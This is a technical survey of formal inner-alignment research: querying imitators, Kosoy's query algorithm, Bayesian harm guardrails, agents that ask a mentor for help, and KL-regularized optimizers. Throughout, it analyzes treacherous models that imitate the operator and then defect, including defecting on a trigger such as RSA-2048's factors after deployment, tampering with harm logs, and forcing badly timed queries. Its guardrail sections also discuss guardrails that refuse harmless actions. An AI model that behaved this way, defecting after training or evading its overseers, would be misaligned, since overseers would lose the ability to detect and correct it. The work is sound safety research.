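An imitator that queries when its hypotheses disagree is safe as long as the true hypothesis stays in its top set, but the proven upper bound on its number of queries grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Either the bound is loose or the problem really requires that many queries. Michael Cohen announced the result in a February 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the comments, Christiano described a case in which any safe learner needs roughly 1/w queries.

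The case has N hypotheses about a deterministic operator and N decisions, each of which could be catastrophic. At each decision, a different hypothesis predicts one action and all the others predict another. At one of these decisions, the hypothesis that differs is the true one, and the action the others predict is catastrophic. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to keep querying the operator.

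With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the querying learner makes about 500 queries on average and at most 999, because the query at the critical decision eliminates every rival hypothesis. The halving algorithm, which makes no queries, would follow the majority of hypotheses and make its only mistake at the critical decision.

Christiano thought w for a human demonstrator was probably below 2^(-10^14), which corresponds to a description of 12.5 terabytes. A mixture's error budget would then be about 69 trillion nats, which is tiny compared with 2^(10^14) queries.

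### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy replied with a sketch of an algorithm that needs far fewer queries when most of the wrong hypotheses are honest mistakes. It assumes two actions, such as waiting and venting, and deterministic hypotheses. The developer must know a lower limit δ on the true policy's prior weight and an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of all treacherous hypotheses. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. At each step, it considers the hypotheses that no answer has contradicted so far and adds up their prior weights, with $p_0$ for those that predict waiting and $p_1$ for those that predict venting. It then follows these rules:

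- If $p_0>p_1+\varepsilon$, or if $p_1=0$, wait.
- If $p_1>p_0+\varepsilon$, or if $p_0=0$, vent.
- Otherwise, query the operator.

The margin ε prevents treacherous hypotheses from deciding the outcome. If waiting leads by more than ε, it would still lead without the treacherous hypotheses, so the learner acts as it would with only the honest ones. If one side has no weight, the remaining hypotheses all agree, and the true one is among them.

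The learner queries only when the two sides are within ε of each other. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, each answer therefore removes about half of it, and after log₂(1/ε) queries no more than about 2ε is left. From then on, the learner may have to ask at every disagreement, as a KWIK learner does. But each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, so it asks at most about 2ε/δ more times. Up to constants, the total is

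$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If ε is 1 in a million and δ is 1 in a billion, about 2,000 queries are enough, whereas a KWIK learner might need nearly a billion. In Christiano's case, almost all the weight is treacherous, so ε is close to 1 and the bound rises back to about 1/δ.

The saving depends on the assumption that a predictor built only from honest hypotheses is safe. Kosoy found this assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification. It fails for the operator who vents at high pressure unless a certain alarm is on. The hypothesis that leaves out the alarm is honest but has 128 times the weight of the true one. When the alarm first sounds at high pressure, venting can lead by far more than ε, in which case Kosoy's learner vents without asking. An imitator with the true hypothesis in its top set would have called the operator. Kosoy also noted that a series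 of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis, as with the three valves that burst a pipe only in combination.

Christiano agreed that the algorithm settles how many queries are needed for Bayesian learners and deterministic humans. For random demonstrators, he expected the number to be of order (ε/δ)², because a treacherous hypothesis can then shift probabilities slightly instead of making one outright error. If ε/δ were 1,000, that would mean something like a million queries. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over, since a series of probabilities can approach zero and still have an infinite sum.

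Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + η of the demonstrator's, for a small η. He wanted this for schemes combining a very large number of imitated decisions, and he thought the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 1/η. Cohen believed that the imitator could achieve such a bound but hadn't proved it. The closest bound in his paper has a constant factor of about 40 and depends on w. Cohen was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm.

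### The ratio of treacherous to honest weight

Cohen considered Christiano's case preposterous as a picture of real learning. If the first thing a learner sees is a paragraph of text, he argued, at least half of the hypotheses heavier than the truth would have predicted different text. As long as observations keep ruling out hypotheses at this rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. This may stop once the remaining hypotheses can all predict correctly and err only on purpose. By then, the truth's weight has risen from about 2^(-10^14) to roughly the ratio of honest to treacherous weight, and the number of remaining queries grows with the inverse of that ratio.

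Even the logarithmic stage is long. The true hypothesis can gain weight only as fast as the operator's actions provide information that the mixture didn't predict, so going from 2^(-10^14) to nearly 1 takes 12.5 terabytes of such information. Christiano pointed out that Cohen's theorem doesn't cover this stage, and that an argument that relies on this stage needs a separate theorem.

He was more worried about the ratio. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he wouldn't be surprised if the honest version needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That difference is one part in ten billion, but it makes the ratio 2^100. The table shows the worst case for several gaps, with each rival deviating at a different step and the operator answering one query a minute.

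| Extra bits the honest hypothesis needs | Queries | Time to answer them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1 million | 2 years |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.4 × 10^24 years |

In a run of a million steps, a gap of 20 bits could already force a query at practically every step.

Cohen replied that a large weight alone doesn't mean a rival takes many queries to stop. A single rival with a thousand times the truth's weight takes only one. Christiano answered that if one treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there are about 2^100 treacherous programs no longer than the honest one, because up to 100 bits can be added to the shorter program. If the added bits were meaningless, all the copies would deviate at the same step and a single query would eliminate them. But the bits could also specify when to deviate, and 100 bits can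 specify any step in any run that people could carry out.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest hypothesis is shorter, because a treacherous one also needs a rule for when to depart from the truth. Christiano objected that a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it, so a program that derives a description of a human could be shorter than a direct description of that human. He added that if Cohen's argument worked, developers could just use the simplest model without any queries.

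Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, makes a similar point about the inner alignment problem, the risk that training selects a model with goals of its own. The problem would disappear if someone proved that such models always have longer descriptions than honest ones. But Demski suspects that a short piece of inserted code could make any hypothesis treacherous. Honest and treacherous hypotheses would then never differ much in length, and it would be hard to be confident that the treacherous ones are always longer.

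Kosoy tried to lower the ratio by changing the prior. Part of the treacherous hypotheses' advantage comes from the bits an honest hypothesis needs to locate one demonstrator in a simulated universe. In Kosoy's prior, each program's output passes through a large, randomly wired finite-state machine. Every hypothesis gets this machine, so an honest one no longer needs extra bits for a complicated way of reading off the demonstrator's actions. Christiano had considered something similar and worried about "giant" universes that run every possible computation and rely on the machine to pick one out. Kosoy calculated that a random machine would be very unlikely to pick the right one, so this trick would use more bits than it saved. Christiano remained wary of the whole approach because an attacker can exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, since beings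 who evolved in universes that a flawed prior favors would tend to share the flaw and aim at the wrong targets.

### Whether rivals deviate together

If a billion rivals deviate at the same step, one query eliminates them all, but if each deviates at a different step, the operator has to answer a billion queries. Cohen expected many of them to deviate at the same steps, because a false prediction does much more damage at some moments than at others. Spreading out their deviations would help the rivals as a group by exhausting the operator, but a rival that deviates early and gets caught gains nothing.

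Christiano replied that if the chance of a query is 99.99% at a crowded moment, a rival would do better to choose a quieter one. Suppose the owner allows a billion queries and there are two billion competent rivals. Some of the two billion best opportunities must then have at most about a one-half chance of a query. The rivals' expected harm is therefore at least half the harm available at the two-billionth-best opportunity.

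Cohen answered that the rivals move first, so a deviation itself triggers the query. A rival's only chance is that others deviate first and that the owner tires of the queries and quietly raises α. Cohen doubted that any rival would deviate first.

Cohen is right as long as α stays fixed and the truth stays in the top set, because the imitator has no limit on its total queries. Christiano's argument applies to an owner who sets such a limit and turns the queries off when it is reached. Cohen preferred to judge the burden of querying by the share of steps with a query instead of the total number of queries. By that standard, a rival that first deviates after ten years adds little burden, since it adds one query in ten years.

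Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", thought treacherous models might coordinate. Cohen replied that they can't communicate, and that a model that defects benefits from the others' restraint without having to show any itself. Another commenter suggested that a treacherous model might prefer a takeover by another to a 0.1% chance of its own. Cohen thought most would find both outcomes nearly worthless. Coordination can increase the number of queries, but it can't make the learner take a catastrophic action while the top set contains the true model.

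### When α is too large

Koen Holtman described what happens when the truth isn't in that set. In his example, a human works alone with an agent and will smash it with a hammer if it misbehaves. There are 10 billion equally weighted hypotheses, and all but the true one describe planners with various goals of their own. These planners behave as the human expects until the human is distracted, then kill the human.

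With equal weights, the n-th hypothesis has a 1/n share of the running total, so α = 10^-4 gives a top set of 10,000. Ties break arbitrarily, and if they break at random, the true hypothesis has a one in a million chance of being included. Without it, the hypotheses in the top set all predict the fatal action, so the imitator takes that action without asking. If α is below 10^-10, the top set contains every hypothesis, including the true one, which predicts a different action, and one query eliminates all the rivals. Holtman said this case was much better than he had expected. Both outcomes are consistent with the α/w bound on the chance of losing the truth, since the bound is a million, and therefore vacuous, when α = 10^-4.

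Cohen had said that wrong hypotheses eventually lose their weight, but in this example they lose it too late. After the killing, every query returns no action because nobody is left to answer. The hypotheses that predicted an answer lose their weight, and the imitator settles on the hypothesis that the demonstrator had always intended to die. It then does nothing forever, exactly as that hypothesis predicts, an outcome Holtman called "a somewhat unusual solution to the inner alignment problem".

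Demski doubted that a practical top set could contain the true hypothesis. To include an exact copy of even a deterministic person, the imitator might have to run around 10^100 hypotheses. Demski also worried that a rival hypothesis could, by luck, predict better than the best benign one and push it out of the set. This is a serious problem for a fixed list of the top 100 hypotheses, especially if none of them is exactly right. Cohen's rule avoids it by making α smaller than w, which makes the set enormous.

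### Control over the timing of queries

A treacherous hypothesis in the top set can determine when the imitator queries the operator, though not when the imitator errs. Demski considered this the objection most likely to rule out the method. The hypothesis could force a query when the operator is likely to give a poor answer, or when asking is dangerous. For example, a self-driving car might stop to ask for guidance during an evasive maneuver. At the plant, the hypothesis could first disagree when the pressure left two seconds to act, and the imitator would then call an operator who might be asleep.

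With a deterministic operator, a rival can force a badly timed query only once, because the operator's answer eliminates it. But one such query may be enough to cause harm, and many rivals could each force one. Kosoy's algorithm has the same weakness. It relies on the assumption that replacing a prediction with a query never makes safe behavior unsafe, which Kosoy said people should question. Christiano raised the possibility of many AI systems stopping at once to wait for humans.

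If the owner keeps the operator nearby until learning is complete, the operator might have to stay on call for as long as the plant runs. Demski points out that the last disagreement between two programs can come extremely late. For programs up to a given length, the delay can be as long as the longest time any program of that length can run before it halts, and this maximum grows with program length faster than any function a computer can calculate.

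Queries also don't help against a hypothesis that attacks without making a false prediction. Kosoy's example was a computation that affects the outside world through the hardware it runs on. The best defense Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

### One trained network in place of many hypotheses

All of this describes a learner that tracks many hypotheses at once, but developers usually train a single neural network by gradient descent. Hubinger initially objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that may have goals of their own. Hubinger accepted this and became more enthusiastic about the work, but still thought most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent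 differs from Bayesian updating.

Hubinger compared gradient descent to a MAP learner, because it ends up with whichever well-performing network is easiest to reach. If that network is treacherous, an honest one elsewhere doesn't help, because the learner never runs it. Christiano agreed that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running all of the relevant ones could multiply the computation for each decision by ε/δ.

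Kosoy denied that there is a sharp line between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, and expected any effective learning algorithm to need roughly as much data as a Bayesian one. Developers could train many networks from different random starting points and treat them as the top set. They could also estimate a network's confidence with an approximation for very wide networks.

The value of this depends on how independent the networks are. Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe network. If the runs are independent, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one safe network, and 44 runs have a 99% chance. One is enough, because its disagreement triggers a query. If all the runs succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10% however many networks the developer trains. Demski thinks that uncertainty about whether a training method is safe is almost entirely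 uncertainty about whether all the runs will succeed or all will fail. Hubinger cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that larger networks vary even less.

Vladimir Mikulik raised the same concern in the 2021 discussion. He argued that networks trained the same way share biases and may share strange errors, so an ensemble might not contain anything like the true demonstrator. He would still feel safer with an ensemble than with one network, but thought an ensemble only made the problem less severe. Cohen agreed that errors could be correlated, and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

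### Training a network to ask

Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognize its own uncertainty. It would practice on a large number of invented environments drawn from a simplicity prior, without any contact with the real world. A query would earn nothing. A prediction would earn a reward such as

$$1-0.9\cdot\max_i\frac{p_i+0.001}{q_i+0.001}$$

where $p_i$ is the network's probability for outcome i and $q_i$ is the true one. (The constants here are only illustrations.) A perfect prediction earns 0.1. If the network gives a 1% probability to something that never happens, it loses 8.9. The network should therefore predict only when it is confident that it isn't overrating any outcome, which is the kind of error that matters most for safety.

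Hubinger replied that high reward in training doesn't show what a network will do later. A treacherous network could behave well until it received a signal its trainers couldn't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had managed to factor. Trials without that signal can't expose such a network.

Kosoy argued that the network couldn't make this distinction if the real environment came from the same distribution as the invented ones. If the network does well in n invented runs, each as long as the real one, its chance of failing in the real run is of order 1/n. This bound would cover the critical step because it applies to any failure during the run. But reducing that chance to about 1 in 10,000 for a million-step run takes on the order of 10 billion steps of practice. Kosoy called this amount of practice prohibitive, though not exponentially so.

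Hubinger doubted that any competitive system could be kept from recognizing whether it was still in training. For example, a system with access to internet text could work out the date. The two eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in the assumption that the real environment is drawn from the training distribution, and Hubinger seriously questioned whether that assumption was realistic.

### Frozen weights

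The bounds stop applying once developers freeze a network's weights, as Christiano pointed out in 2016. If a frozen network chooses the wrong valve in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 steps, it makes that mistake about 1,000 times in a million steps. After its first such mistake, a Bayesian learner that sees a deterministic operator's actions would rule out every hypothesis that predicted the wrong valve.

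A language model with fixed weights can still adapt to text in its context, so its predictions can depend on the history. But this corrects a mistake only if someone puts the right action into the context, and the theorems don't guarantee that the model will respond to it as Bayes' rule requires. The alternative, described in Shah's summary of Cohen's result, is never to stop training. The limit on total error then applies only if the training algorithm has such a limit, and Cohen noted that neural networks don't have one.

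### The case that imitators are safe anyway

In an *AI Magazine* essay, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators are probably safe even without such a bound. They answer six arguments for the opposite view, most of which involve a part of the network taking over to pursue its own goals. In effect, they argue that treacherous hypotheses have little weight in trained networks.

Two of the six arguments come from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that an imitator needs subroutines that plan, and that a planner will find it useful to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subroutine can work out a plan without anything in the network carrying it out, and that a subroutine that exists to improve a prediction has no reason to model anything that happens after the prediction. David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description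 of skilled human work than "achieve it as a human would". But a model has to fit all the data, and no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a system that comes to believe it is a character in a story about a dangerous AI. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitation of a human author would contain only plans that a human author could think of.

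In the sixth argument, a goal-directed part of the network understands that it is in training, imitates the human perfectly so that training leaves it alone, and pursues its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter first reply that nothing this part observes requires it to believe in a world that continues after the next update to the network. Their second reply is that it does nothing useful during training, because another part of the network already computes what the human would do and the goal-directed part only approves the result. A constant "yes" would do the same job, so training should wear the goal-directed part down and replace it with one.

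They concede that the argument isn't conclusive and that it gets more complicated if both parts share parameters. It also doesn't establish how quickly training wears down the treacherous part. If that part survives until the developers freeze the parameters, training can't wear it down any further, and even a small remaining weight on it can exceed the 1 in 10,000 risk that the plant's owner will accept.

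The essay's conclusion covers only imitators. Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term are much more dangerous. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning after imitation, so the essay doesn't show that the finished systems are safe.

### Bayesian bounds for networks

Sterkenburg (2026) observes that researchers now regularly invoke Solomonoff induction as a possible way to understand deep learning. If trained networks behaved like Solomonoff's predictor, its bound on total error might apply to them too. The full bound can't apply, because of a conflict that Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can simulate it and always do the opposite of what it predicts is most likely. A trained network is a predictor of this kind, so there is some computable demonstrator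 that it gets wrong at every step.

A more modest approach is to limit the hypotheses to policies that one network can represent. Suppose the network has a billion 16-bit parameters and the prior treats all settings equally. Each setting then has weight 2^-16,000,000,000, which gives an error budget of 11 billion nats. But many settings may produce the same policy, and their weights add up. If fixing a million parameters is enough to reproduce the operator's policy whatever the others are, the policy's total weight w is at least 2^-16,000,000 and the budget falls to about 11 million nats. For a deterministic operator, that budget is still too large to limit the errors in a run of a million steps.

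Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks. The title refers to singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning on networks, and algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Solomonoff induction. Unlike the usual bound from singular learning theory, Bushnaq's holds even when new data come from a different distribution than the training data. This matters for a plant that trains its assistant during months of low pressure and then relies on it when the pressure rises.

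A bound of this kind cannot determine on its own when the errors will occur. A network that can represent the operator's policy may also represent a rival that copies her until step T and then diverges, and any correct theorem has to allow for the resulting error. Ruling it out would require a limit on how many parameter settings produce such rivals. Bushnaq's theorem also assumes Bayesian learning, so developers who use gradient descent would still have to show that the trained network predicts like a mixture of all the parameter settings.

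## 2024–2026: bounds on harm at each step, and optimisers that use the leftover probability

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the chance of harm separately for each proposed action. The plant's owner wants to know, before the assistant acts, whether the next action could destroy the plant. A bound on total error is not enough to tell, because all of the remaining error may fall on the next step.

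Their hypotheses describe the world as well as the operator. Each one gives a probability that an action proposed in the present situation will lead to harm. A guardrail, a check between the agent and the plant, rejects any action whose estimated chance of harm is above a threshold.

Suppose two hypotheses fit the plant's log equally well. The first has a current weight of 0.99 and implies that opening a certain valve is harmless. The second, which is true, has a weight of 0.01 and implies that opening the valve will destroy the plant. The weighted average risk is 1%, so a guardrail that uses the average with a 5% threshold lets the valve open. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis puts the risk at 100% and keeps the valve shut. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee on which one unknown member has the correct theory, so the true risk can't be higher than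 the committee's highest estimate.

### Which hypotheses count as plausible

The simplest case is a series of independent observations from one fixed distribution. The guardrail takes its estimate from the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. Suppose the list of hypotheses is countable, the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, and no two hypotheses give the same distribution. Then the true hypothesis's weight almost surely approaches 1, so after some finite number of observations it remains the heaviest. From that point on, the estimate isn't too low. It is exact if the guardrail picks the true hypothesis, and a lighter hypothesis can have as large a product only if its harm probability is higher.

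The guardrail's estimate can be far too high, though. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.95 and assigns a risk of 0.001, while a rival with the remaining 0.05 assigns a risk of 0.5, the guardrail uses 0.5. The theorem also gives no number of observations after which the estimate is safe to use, so the owner can't tell whether the log is long enough. And the independence assumption rules out a rival that makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis until step T, which is the case that worries the owner.

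For dependent observations, the truth's weight has at most a chance δ of ever falling below δw, as the argument about the reciprocal weight showed. Dividing by that lower limit gives a bound that holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{truth})\;\le\;\frac{\max_\nu\, w_\nu(h)\,P(\text{harm}\mid\nu)}{\delta\,w}$$

If w and δ are both 0.01, the denominator is 0.0001, so the bound exceeds 100% whenever some hypothesis has a product above 0.0001. As a result, it rarely permits any action.

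A better bound uses the top set from the 2022 paper on imitation. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is in the top set throughout, and at every step and for every proposed action,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{truth})\;\le\;\max_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top set}}P(\text{harm}\mid\nu)$$

The querying imitator takes the lowest probability of each action across the top set, while this guardrail takes the highest probability of harm.

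### What a limit on each step costs

This bound applies at every step T, however late, and the failure probability δ covers the whole run. But the bound doesn't limit the sum of the risks the guardrail accepts. If the threshold is 10% and every action carries exactly that risk, the chance of a disaster within 25 steps is 93%. To keep the total accepted risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million steps, the threshold would have to be 1 in 10 billion. Any hypothesis in the top set could then block an action by assigning it a 1 in a billion chance of harm.

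The plant may lose a lot of useful work this way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action, and they do not bound how often this happens. If the guardrail never lets anyone press a harmless button, the log will contain no evidence that the button is harmless, and the hypothesis that predicts harm may keep its weight. The querying imitator avoids this problem because the operator's answer tests the hypotheses that disagreed. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions.

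Some refusals of safe behavior may be unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an agent may run, where a program is dangerous if its behavior has some nontrivial property. No algorithm can block every dangerous program and no others, so a guardrail that blocks all the dangerous ones must also block some safe ones. A finite blacklist can't even block all the dangerous ones. These results concern arbitrary programs. Checking valve settings is easier, and false alarms there come mainly from uncertainty about the plant.

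### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten random yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. All 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start. Random noise makes each payout vary. If a payout exceeds a threshold, set near the best lever's average payout, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable levers are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode has at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

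With α near 0, the top-set guardrail rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the weighted average, though it sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as cautious as the top-set guardrail with a small α, although the game violates its assumptions. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because the small risks added up.

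In a separate test, the agent pulled levers at random with no guardrail and no explosions. For large α, the top-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. Since w is 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. But for levers with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. Most of the successes came from safer levers, where an underestimate matters less. The game is also an easy test, because the payouts keep providing evidence about the hidden list and no hypothesis can match the truth until pull 25 and only then differ from it.

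### Records of harm, and who makes the estimate

A guardrail has to learn about harm from records, which can be wrong. One hypothesis might define harm as actual damage to the plant, and another as whatever the damage log reports. They make the same predictions while the log works. If it fails, the data favor the second hypothesis, which is wrong. A small enough α keeps both hypotheses in the top set until the first failure, with high probability. Until then, the guardrail can refuse an action that would tamper with the log, as long as the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm. It may lose this protection after the first failure.

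Bengio and colleagues list calculating the estimates among their open problems, since exact Bayesian weights are usually infeasible to compute and an agent could learn to exploit errors in a network that approximates them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the related worry that the network itself might have goals. They propose training it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, recording most text as claims that somebody made instead of as facts. Training never rewards the network for the consequences of its answers. Once deployed, the system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount.

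A dangerous network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such networks are rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in the training favors them. Under assumptions to this effect, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one. The argument covers harms that take many coordinated errors, but not harms that a single mistake can cause, such as destroying a plant by opening the wrong valve. The guarantee also compares the network's estimates with the posterior, which can itself be wrong. In the two-hypothesis example, a network that matched the posterior perfectly would put the risk of opening the valve at 1%, when it is actually 100%.

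### Asking for help without a prior

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian weights because computing them is intractable in complex environments. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who follows a fixed policy. The agent never finds out how risky its actions were. Under the product measure described earlier, the agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's chance. Both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor should approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

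Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose each situation is a random reading between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. A coin toss determines the right action in each section, so an answer in one section doesn't help the learner in the others. A wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe at its center.

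An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps gets answers in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, which leaves the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor always avoids it. With suitably chosen numbers of sections, the agent's chance approaches zero as the run gets longer, even if it knows all the readings in advance.

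### What similarity has to do

The positive result needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. Write π for the mentor's policy and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x. The assumption is that for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

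$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|$$

This isn't enough by itself, since the example with 10,000 sections satisfies it with L = 1. The mentor's policy must also come from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The class needs a finite Littlestone dimension against a full adversary, but if the situations are partly random, a finite VC dimension, the usual condition for learning from random examples, is enough. Learnability isn't enough by itself either. If every departure from the mentor is fatal, the agent must avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that this can be impossible with few queries even when the class has finite VC dimension and the situations are partly random.

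Under both conditions, a learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action when asked. If none is similar enough, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives a version that needs fewer queries. Suppose a single number describes each situation and the run has a million steps. The agent asks for help at about 32,000 random steps and treats two situations as similar if they differ by at most 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 32 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.001 × L, so the total risk is at most about 0.03 × L. The 2024 algorithm would ask about 100,000 times and lower this bound to about 0.01 × L.

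These figures get much worse as the number of measurements grows. For n measurements and T steps, the newer version's share of queries and its regret both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors. The table shows only this factor.

| Measurements per situation | Factor after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
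| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

For a plant with 100 gauges, the theorem therefore permits a query at nearly every step of any run that could actually happen.

The similarity assumption also rules out danger that appears abruptly. Suppose waiting is safe at 99.9 bar but bursts a pipe at 100.1 bar, where the operator would vent. Copying the 99.9-bar action at 100.1 bar then raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 1 over a difference of 0.2 bar, so L must be at least 5 per bar. If readings on either side of the limit can be 0.002 bar apart, L must be at least 500 per bar, and if the limit is perfectly sharp, no finite L works.

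The 2025 paper answers a similar objection with the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good encoding would not represent the two spots as similar. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding, or L, as long as it can measure the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case.

This makes the agent's task easier, but its measure of distance must reflect where the danger lies. In the plant with 1,000 alarms, if every alarm counts equally, each new combination is at least one unit from all earlier ones. The agent therefore asks about every new combination, and there are 2^1000 possible combinations. If the measure leaves out the one alarm that matters, the agent may treat a deadly situation as familiar and act without asking. Stretching the scale near a danger point can satisfy the assumption, but it increases the range of possible situations,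 and the bound on queries grows with the n-th power of that range.

Plaut and colleagues had asked whether such an agent could also earn a high reward when nobody can reset the environment. The 2025 paper proves that it can, under the same kinds of assumptions. The agent can fall behind the mentor by reaching worse situations or by acting worse in the situations it reaches. Because the agent never observes the risks, a single run satisfies the safety bound for every risk function the assumption allows. The proof applies the bound to risk functions that represent the environment's transition probabilities, which limits how far the agent's situations can drift from the mentor's. Earlier bounds of this kind, including Kosoy's, required a finite number of situations. But Kosoy's agent could eventually outperform its advisor, while this result guarantees only that the agent will come close to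 the mentor's performance.

### An optimizer held close to an imitator

So far, the danger has come from what a learner doesn't know. An agent that pursues reward can exploit that ignorance. Developers often train a language model to imitate text, then train it further to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from the imitator. The penalty is the KL divergence, usually with the agent's distribution as the first argument, which is the safer order.

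If the reward is R(a) and each nat of divergence costs β, the best policy has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to analyze image generators:

$$p^*(a)=\frac1Z\,p_{\text{base}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Here p_base is the imitator's probability, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the operator never opens the wrong valve, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 1 in a million. If opening it earns one more unit of reward than the alternative and β is 0.05, the exponential multiplies the odds by about 485 million, to about 485 to 1 in favour of opening the valve. The agent's policy then has a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats from the imitator's. If the imitator had given the action a probability of exactly zero, no reward could have raised it.

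*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a general problem. An agent that stays close to an imitator may not be close to the operator, even when the imitator is. In this example, the operator's policy is only a millionth of a nat from the imitator, and an agent that copied the imitator exactly would be at zero distance from it. The KL divergence from that agent to the operator is still infinite, because the agent might open a valve that she never would.

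Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator ξ that uses Solomonoff's prior. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, h the history so far and U the agent's utility function. For any target v below the best achievable utility, some policy π exceeds v while staying within this divergence over the rest of the run, in bits:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

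As before, K is the length of the shortest program. The first two terms are small if the reward and the event are simple to describe. The third is the description length of the product of v and the imitator's probability for the history, and one can choose v to make that product a simple number. The constant d covers the code for a search over policies, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

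For each hypothesis about the operator, the proof constructs a second one that copies it until E happens and then follows the reward-seeking policy. If the extra code takes 50 bits, these altered hypotheses hold at least a 2^-50 share of the imitator's weight, and nothing before E counts against them. If their share is exactly 2^-50, an imitator acting by itself would follow one of them in only about one in 10^15 runs. But an optimizer can always follow the reward-seeking policy with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 50 bits, or 34.7 nats, however long the run is.

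The altered hypotheses have the same form as the treacherous ones from earlier sections, but they don't need to involve planning or have more weight than the true hypothesis. Ordinary uncertainty about what the operator would do in a new situation can have the same effect, because the agent uses it to pursue reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could secure it by controlling how people assign reward. The theorem then implies that a safe divergence budget has to be small.

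More training data barely helps, because it affects the bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

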